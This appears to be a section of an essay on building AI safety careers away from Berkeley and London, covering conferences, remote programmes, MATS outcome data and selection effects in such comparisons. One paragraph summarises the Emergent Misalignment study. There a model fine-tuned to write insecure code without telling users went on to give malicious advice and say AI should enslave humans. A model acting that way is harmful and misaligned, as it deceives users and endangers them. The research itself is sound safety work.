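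These surveys probably overstate the benefits of every kind of event. In *The best EA Global yet*, CEA says it expects to overestimate connections because the people who take part most are also the most likely to reply. Only 5–10% of attendees answer its follow-up surveys. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports a higher response rate, with 523 of 1,596 attendees in 2025 giving an average recommendation score of 9.07. Virtual events are also easier to get into, so their attendees may be less experienced and less able to turn a conversation into a project.

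Smaller gatherings aren't necessarily better for meeting people. CEA compared in-person retreats with EAGx conferences in late 2022 and found about the same number of new connections per person (6.8 and 7.1), although the retreats cost nearly twice as much. Most of these retreats were for organisers of effective altruism groups, whereas a week of joint research might produce fewer but closer connections.

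CEA's online conference, *EA Connect 2025* (2025), had more than 3,000 registrations. The organisers expected over 1,500 newcomers and had recruited about 120 mentors for 15-minute meetings. Giving each newcomer one meeting would have taken more than three hours per mentor, and the organisers warned that some people would miss out. Newcomers could still message anyone, but only people accepted to an earlier conference could request meetings with other experienced attendees.

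### Choosing by need

For learning, a local cohort is usually the best choice, because it provides weekly company and lets people keep their income. People in a city without one may not have to wait for TARA. AI Safety Collab handles applications and scheduling centrally, so a local organiser mainly has to advertise the course and find facilitators, and can add in-person meetings. CeSIA provides a free textbook and guides for facilitators. An introductory reading course needs less expertise than TARA's programming sessions, which would be hard to run without someone like TARA's remote assistant.

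An in-person regional conference is a good place to start looking for collaborators. It costs the organisers less than EA Global and produces about as many connections. For researchers who can't get a visa or afford the fare, a fully virtual event is a better choice than an online ticket to a hybrid one. In either case, arranging a few meetings in advance with people who work on the same problem is probably more useful than collecting many contacts. Researchers can then use weekly calls to find out whether they work well together.

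A conference can also lead to a job. One attendee at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2024 met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow. Another applied for several posts after talking to people at safety organisations, and a small organisation eventually offered them the job of chief operating officer. But hiring managers in the field most trust evidence from having worked with a candidate, which a research visit, particularly one as long as ARC's, can provide and half an hour at a conference can't. TARA's organisers admitted that they hadn't done enough to connect their first graduates with fellowships and jobs. They could help by arranging shorter visits during participants' annual leave, with a small project to continue by video afterwards.

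## Careers and influence of researchers who never move to a hub

A programmer who finishes TARA in Sydney, or a SPAR mentee whose first paper has gone well, may wonder whether they can build a career without moving to a hub. They would want to know whether people who stay are less likely to find lasting paid research work than equally able and experienced people who move, and whether others use their results less.

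Let Y₁ be how a person's career would turn out if they moved to a hub, and Y₀ how it would turn out if they stayed. The cost of staying is the average of

Y₁ − Y₀

among people with the same ability and experience. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. A study therefore has to compare people who moved with others who stayed, which works only if the two groups were alike to begin with.

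### How hiring distorts the comparison

Researchers who move to a hub and those who never do are seldom alike, because employers at the hubs hire away some of the best people. Suppose 100 people enter the field through remote programmes and 20 of them do strong work. Employers in Berkeley and London hire 12 of the 20, who move. The other eight stay, perhaps for the reason given in *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, that people who move can lose nearly all their social ties. Suppose also that, wherever they live, strong researchers have a 60% chance of a lasting career and everyone else has a 5% chance.

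| | Moved to a hub | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 88 |
| Strong researchers | 12 (100%) | 8 (9%) |
| Expected lasting careers | 7.2 (60%) | 8.8 (10%) |

In this example, movers are six times as likely to have a lasting career, even though moving doesn't improve anyone's ability or prospects. Comparing the 12 strong movers with the eight strong stayers would correctly show no benefit from moving, because the rate is 60% in both groups. But that comparison requires knowing who was strong before anyone moved.

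Selection can also make remote workers look better than average. An employer that allows remote work only for exceptional candidates, as MATS does for its impact analyst, will tend to have exceptional remote staff. In the comments on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, one organisation that preferred fellows to work in its London office mentioned having one fully remote fellow the year before. That person's results would be weak evidence of how most people would do remotely.

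A survey of current addresses would also misclassify people who move to a hub and then go home. If three of the 12 movers lose their jobs and return to their home cities, the survey will count them as remote researchers without careers. To avoid this, a study would have to group people by whether they had ever moved to a hub.

### Records that could answer the question

A good study would need a measure of ability from before anyone moved, a record of where people lived, and outcomes several years later for everyone, including those who gave up. MATS already has a possible measure of ability. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS scored applicants in empirical research with the formula

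score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. Half of T comes from machine learning engineering, 30% from software engineering and 20% from mathematics. About 2,200 people applied to the programme as a whole, roughly 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers.

MATS fellows worked in Berkeley, in London or remotely, so MATS could compare fellows who had similar application scores but worked in different places. The comparison would be imperfect, partly because a language model graded the applications and its scores may miss much of what makes a good researcher. Whether a fellow could work remotely also depended on the mentor, and mentors who prefer video calls may supervise differently from those who want fellows in the office.

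A study comparing how many hub and remote researchers go on to lasting jobs would need a lot of people. If the true rates were 60% for hub researchers and 40% for remote ones, the study would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates were 60% and 50%, it would need nearly 400 in each. With 120 fellows in a round, MATS would have to combine several years of data.

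American visa lotteries might provide a fairer comparison, because chance decides who can move. Among people with a sponsoring employer, those who lose the lottery should be as able on average as those who win. But few safety researchers are likely to enter in any one year, and some of those who lose would move to another hub, such as London, instead.

MATS may soon have better records. In September 2026 it described its understanding of its own impact as too qualitative and advertised for an analyst to collect data on fellows' careers and research, and to estimate what the programme added after accounting for selection effects. Recording where fellows live each year would take little effort and let MATS study location as well.

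### The MATS extension of 2024

The closest comparison comes from an extension that MATS ran from April to July 2024. After the ten-week main programme, 50 fellows applied to continue their research, and MATS accepted 36. About 45% worked at the LISA office in London, 11% at FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% remotely, which is consistent with 16, 4 and 16 people.

These groups were probably more alike than movers and stayers usually are. To get in, fellows needed a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a research plan that reviewers considered good. Nobody dropped out. The remote fellows mainly gave visas and personal preference as their reasons for working remotely, neither of which has much to do with research ability.

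About 75% of the fellows published a paper, forum post or code. MATS is inconsistent about how many published a peer-reviewed paper. In one place it says 57% of the whole group did, which would be about 20 people, and in another it says 57% of those who had published anything did, which would be about 15.

Around five months after the extension, MATS collected career information from 18 fellows. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers and four were doing doctorates. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research.

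MATS didn't publish these results by location, and the surveys couldn't support such a comparison. The survey at the end of the extension had 16 replies, mostly from people at the London office, and MATS doesn't say where the 18 people in the later follow-up had worked. Even if half of those 18 had been remote, each remote fellow would account for 11 percentage points of the remote group's result, so one person's bad luck could look like an effect of working remotely. Because half of the 36 fellows didn't reply to the follow-up, the share of all fellows working full-time on AI safety could have been anywhere from 31%, if none of the nonrespondents were, to 81%, if all of them were.

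Of the fellows who signed up for the London office, 25% used it infrequently and 17% used it little or not at all, so the fellows were not neatly divided by location. The remote fellows had a research manager, like everyone else, and had already spent ten weeks in the main programme. Comparing them with the London group would therefore show the effect of four more months away from an office, which is much less than the effect of never having moved to a hub.

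MATS could still learn something from this group without another survey. It presumably knows where each of the 36 worked, their papers and forum posts are public, and most employers list their researchers. Looking up all 36 would remove the problem of missing replies, but with only 16 remote fellows, MATS could detect only a very large difference.

### What later alumni data leave out

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Only four came from people whose latest round was the 2024 extension, and the results aren't split by location. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. The employment figures count all four extension alumni as working at an AI safety organisation and all four as working at a frontier lab, so at least one category must be broader than its name suggests.

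Alumni in the survey most often said that MATS had given them better research or technical skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills, which is true if the last three answers are added together. Remote fellows can get a line on a CV and a good reference over video calls, but connections are probably harder to make that way. Splitting the answers by location would show whether remote fellows miss out on connections.

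A larger dataset covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and ERA. Its compiler looked up their profiles by hand and with AI tools, and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. The published results don't include where people lived. One reader building a map of the field suggested location as one of several filters for the data. Public profiles often give a city, and checking all 647 would take about 54 hours at five minutes each. It would help to record where people lived before their first fellowship as well as where they live now.

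### Whether remote programmes feed in-person ones

If the best remote participants soon move to in-person programmes, figures for those who stay remote will look worse. Of the 218 people from MATS in the dataset, 13 (6%) had also done SPAR and nine (4%) had also done AI Safety Camp. At most, then, about one in ten MATS fellows had come through one of these remote programmes first. The share would be lower if anyone had done all three programmes or had done MATS first.

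These 22 people are a small share of the hundreds who have taken part in the remote programmes, so most participants probably don't go on to MATS. The dataset contains just as many links between GovAI and ERA, two fellowships much smaller than MATS, so the connection between SPAR and MATS isn't unusually strong.

But people can also move to a hub without doing one of the nine fellowships. SPAR and AI Safety Camp aren't among the nine, so the dataset leaves out anyone who went from either programme straight to a job in Berkeley or back to their old career. It also misses programmes that people didn't list on their profiles. When Arb Research followed up on AI Safety Camp, it looked for publications and didn't compare people by where they later lived.

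People accepted into MATS usually have to travel. The autumn 2026 round runs from 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London, and MATS offers housing and immigration help for Berkeley. Some fellows will go home afterwards with a mentor and a reference, while others will find a job and stay. A study that counted both groups as having "moved to a hub" would conflate a ten-week visit with a permanent move.

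### Researchers with careers outside the hubs

There is no good data on groups, but individual careers can show what is possible. Steven Byrnes is perhaps the clearest case. Astera's *Steve Byrnes* describes him as a physicist in the Boston area. According to Byrnes's *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*, he began studying the subject in his free time in 2019. A grant from Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, and a donor lottery then supported him from March 2021 to August 2022. (In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a randomly chosen winner decides where the money goes.) Byrnes, already a regular blogger on LessWrong, wrote at the time that the offer had come "out of the blue".

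The Astera Institute, a nonprofit, has funded Byrnes's research since August 2022. He studies how to make an AI safe if it learns the way he thinks the human brain does. One of his ideas is to find out which innate drives make people compassionate and build something similar into the AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour. He still sees serious problems with this plan and with his main alternative.

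Byrnes gets much of his feedback in writing. In a comment on Manifund, he wrote that he couldn't have entered the field without LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. He added that he doesn't live in California and had been only briefly to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley run by the organisation behind LessWrong. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he mentions two conferences and a workshop, and thanks a coworker who found a critical mistake in an early draft, which led him to rethink and rewrite two posts. He has colleagues and regular correspondents, which many independent researchers lack.

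His influence is hard to measure. Several people told him they wanted to cite his 15-part introduction to brain-like AI but couldn't or wouldn't put forum posts in a bibliography, so he posted it on a preprint server as a 200-page PDF. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, interviewed him about his work for its podcast. This suggests that people read his work, but not that any AI developer has used his ideas. He expects them to matter most to developers of a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet.

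Vanessa Kosoy, who developed a mathematical research programme while living in Israel, also began her research in her free time. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she says she had a mathematics degree and a long career in software when she became interested in AI risk. She wrote posts on LessWrong and was invited to workshops, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute eventually offered to pay her. Money from the Long-Term Future Fund later let her do research full-time. She was never an employee of the institute, and in comments collected on her LessWrong profile, she wrote that she received its funding but had no access to its internal work.

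She has since found an institutional base in Israel. According to her more recent profile, *Vanessa Kosoy*, she leads research at the organisation CORAL, directs AI research at the nonprofit ALTER and is a doctoral student at the Technion, an Israeli university, where her thesis covers the same research. ALTER received $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for this work, according to *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

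Specialists have accepted some of Kosoy's results. Her publication database page, *Vanessa Kosoy*, lists at least eight papers since 2019, including two from 2025, one at a leading conference on learning theory and one in the Journal of Machine Learning Research. MATS also lists her as a mentor, so she can teach her methods to people at the hubs. But she has written that readers find her work notoriously hard to understand and that few follow the proofs. Some might understand it better if she explained it in person, so distance could be limiting her readership.

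Stephen Casper has worked outside the two main hubs but has close ties to both. Berkman Klein Center's *Stephen Casper* describes him as an assistant professor at Harvard's school of government, a leader of a MATS research stream and a writer for the International AI Safety Report. He did his doctorate at MIT with a fellowship from the Future of Life Institute. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Stephen Casper* (2025) adds that he had worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and was a research resident at the UK's AI Security Institute while a student. He therefore had far more contact with people at the hubs than a beginner studying at home.

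Universities much further from the hubs also employ safety researchers. Anna Sztyber-Betley of Warsaw University of Technology is one of three authors who contributed equally to a paper in *Nature* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). The paper's other affiliations include organisations in Berkeley and London. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a scientific meeting the Singaporean government organised that May. An academic salary at home makes a researcher less dependent on funders at the hubs. These affiliations don't show how often the two researchers visit colleagues elsewhere or where they trained.

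### What the cases can show

These careers show that someone can do paid safety research for years without settling in the Bay Area or London. Byrnes's and Kosoy's also show one way to do it. Both had a profession before they entered the field, wrote in public while supporting themselves with another job, and received funding from people who already knew their work. Much of that funding came from people and organisations with strong ties to the hubs, so both still depended partly on the hubs.

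The cases can't show how often this route works. Anyone who looks for established researchers outside the hubs will find people who succeeded, because those who failed rarely have a page describing their research. Richard Möhn also worked at a distance and won support from a well-known researcher, but stopped after four years. Nobody knows how many remote researchers stopped like Möhn for each one who succeeded like Byrnes, so one can't calculate a success rate.

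No one can say how these researchers would have done in Berkeley. Byrnes might have found collaborators sooner, or friends there might have persuaded him to study language models, as most of the field does. He thinks the kind of AI he studies gets far too little attention. If he is right, the field benefited because he kept working on an unfashionable subject, though living in Boston may not be why he did.

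The cases are also a poor guide for beginners, who seem to lose more than experienced people when they work apart from colleagues. Kosoy had worked in industry for 16 years, including in management, and Byrnes was a professional physicist.

### Differences between kinds of work

Theory is probably the easiest kind of safety research to do far from a hub, because it needs little computing and no access to a company's models. Byrnes considers long written exchanges central to intellectual progress, and points out that Darwin wrote about 7,500 letters and Einstein about 14,000. But these exchanges require correspondents who understand the work, and few people can judge work like Kosoy's. The Alignment Research Center prefers to have theorists visit for weeks and work at a whiteboard, which suggests that writing isn't always enough.

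Theorists may also miss fewer job opportunities by living away from the hubs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once the best-known employer for this work, has moved towards outreach and policy, as Kosoy told Petillo. She disagrees with its view that there is too little time left to develop a theory. Someone in her position might have more colleagues nearby after moving to Berkeley, but would not necessarily find a job there.

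Researchers can also run experiments on open models from almost anywhere, if they can pay for computing. One example is the research behind the Nature paper. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, for instance by giving malicious advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security.

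The researchers repeated the experiment on open models, so people with no connection to a company could check it. *Emergent Misalignment* has 127 citations, according to MATS's page on the paper. Other researchers later looked inside affected models and found features resembling different personas, including a "toxic" one that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. They could largely undo the damage by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples. Other people tested the finding and built on it, which is the kind of influence a remote researcher might hope for.

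But the team was better connected than a lone beginner working remotely. It included people at Truthful AI in Berkeley and several other organisations. Jan Betley, the first author, had been a software developer for more than ten years before he changed fields in 2023, according to MATS's *Jan Betley*. He had taken part in ARENA and the Astra Fellowship, so connections to the hubs probably helped bring the team together, as with the sparse autoencoder paper.

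For policy research, the best location depends on whom the researcher wants to advise. Singapore's government brought scientists together in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on research priorities, partly to encourage governments and companies to fund safety research. Someone hoping to advise that government would gain more from living in Singapore than in Berkeley. Casper helped write the Singapore Consensus, and he and his co-authors published proposals in 2026 for evaluating open-weight models. Writing such documents gives a researcher a chance to influence policy, but it doesn't show that a government changed anything as a result.

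For researchers who advise on AI policy, a well-known employer may matter more than an address. *Annual Report 2025* from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes a growing number of requests for expert advice, including from AI companies writing their safety policies. Officials and companies already know to ask GovAI. An equally knowledgeable person working alone in Nairobi would first have to persuade them to listen, and moving to London without a job wouldn't change that.

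Distance is the greatest disadvantage in work that depends on contact with AI companies. Even outside critics may need to visit. For example, the Future of Life Institute advertised for an *AI Safety Investigator* to score companies on safety and summarize AI incidents from public and private information, and it required a willingness to travel to the Bay Area. Regular trips may be enough for interviews and building trust, but research on unreleased models usually requires a job at the company or a formal agreement with it.

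Living at a hub doesn't guarantee a job at a frontier lab. Joining one was a common first choice among fellows in the 2024 MATS extension, but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a lab and succeeded. One fellow did join a lab, but in a technical role outside safety. Some fellows worried that leading labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience. A beginner in Warsaw or Bangalore who wants to work at one of these labs may therefore do better to spend those years at a good local software firm than to move to San Francisco first.
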